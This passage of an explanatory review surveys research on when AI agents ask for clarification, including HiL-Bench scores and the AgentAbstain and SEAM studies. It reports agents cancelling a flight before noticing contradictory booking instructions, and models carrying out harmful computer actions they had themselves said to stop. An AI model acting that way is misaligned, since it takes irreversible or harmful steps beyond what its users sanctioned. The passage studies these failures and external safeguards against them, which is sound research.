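Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. It did far better than random requests, asking 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A similar policy that saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked more often when the coin was out of view than when it was in view. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so a level with the coin in a strange place would look familiar to it.

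This result comes from one game and one training method, but Danesh and colleagues' later tests point to the same conclusion. In 10 of their 19 environments, a program designed to detect unfamiliar situations did worse than simple measures of the agent's confidence. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), however, a small language model hands a task to a stronger one when its estimated chance of success is low, and simulations confirm that this confidence-based method fails when the estimates are inaccurate.

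### Do language models ask when they should?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps that appear only once they have started work. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five details removed or made unclear. For example, a request might include the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated person supplies a detail only if the agent asks about it.

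| Model and type of task | Success with all details | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The success rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once about 36 percent of the time, which is close to Claude's result on databases, also based on the best of three attempts. But GPT-5.4 missed about three quarters of the gaps in both kinds of task.

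Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for relevant questions and for the share of gaps it found, and penalizing it for irrelevant questions. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on databases also helped it with programming.

A programmer can usually fix a wrong guess in code, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes actions that an agent can't take back. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction.

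The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task and refuse or ask about the other. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the first kind correctly and 59.1 percent of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but progress up to then had been uneven. Recent Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse.

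An agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would be permanent, because the answer is then worth more. The models showed no extra caution in such cases. Among tasks whose ordinary version they could do, they correctly held back 57.2 percent of the time when the task involved changing something and 58.6 percent when it only required a report.

When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74 percent of failures came after the agent had received it from a tool. *SEAM* (2026), a November study of agents that operate a computer, similarly found that models sometimes failed to act on their own judgement. When asked about the pages in harmful tasks, models that reasoned in writing said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of cases. When they carried out the tasks, they went through with 18 to 51 percent of the harmful actions, including many they had said to stop.

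This is a reason not to leave the decision to ask entirely to the model. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a separate check blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent then has to ask, verify the fact or hand over the task. This check could have stopped the flight cancellation, but only if it detected the contradiction that the models overlooked.
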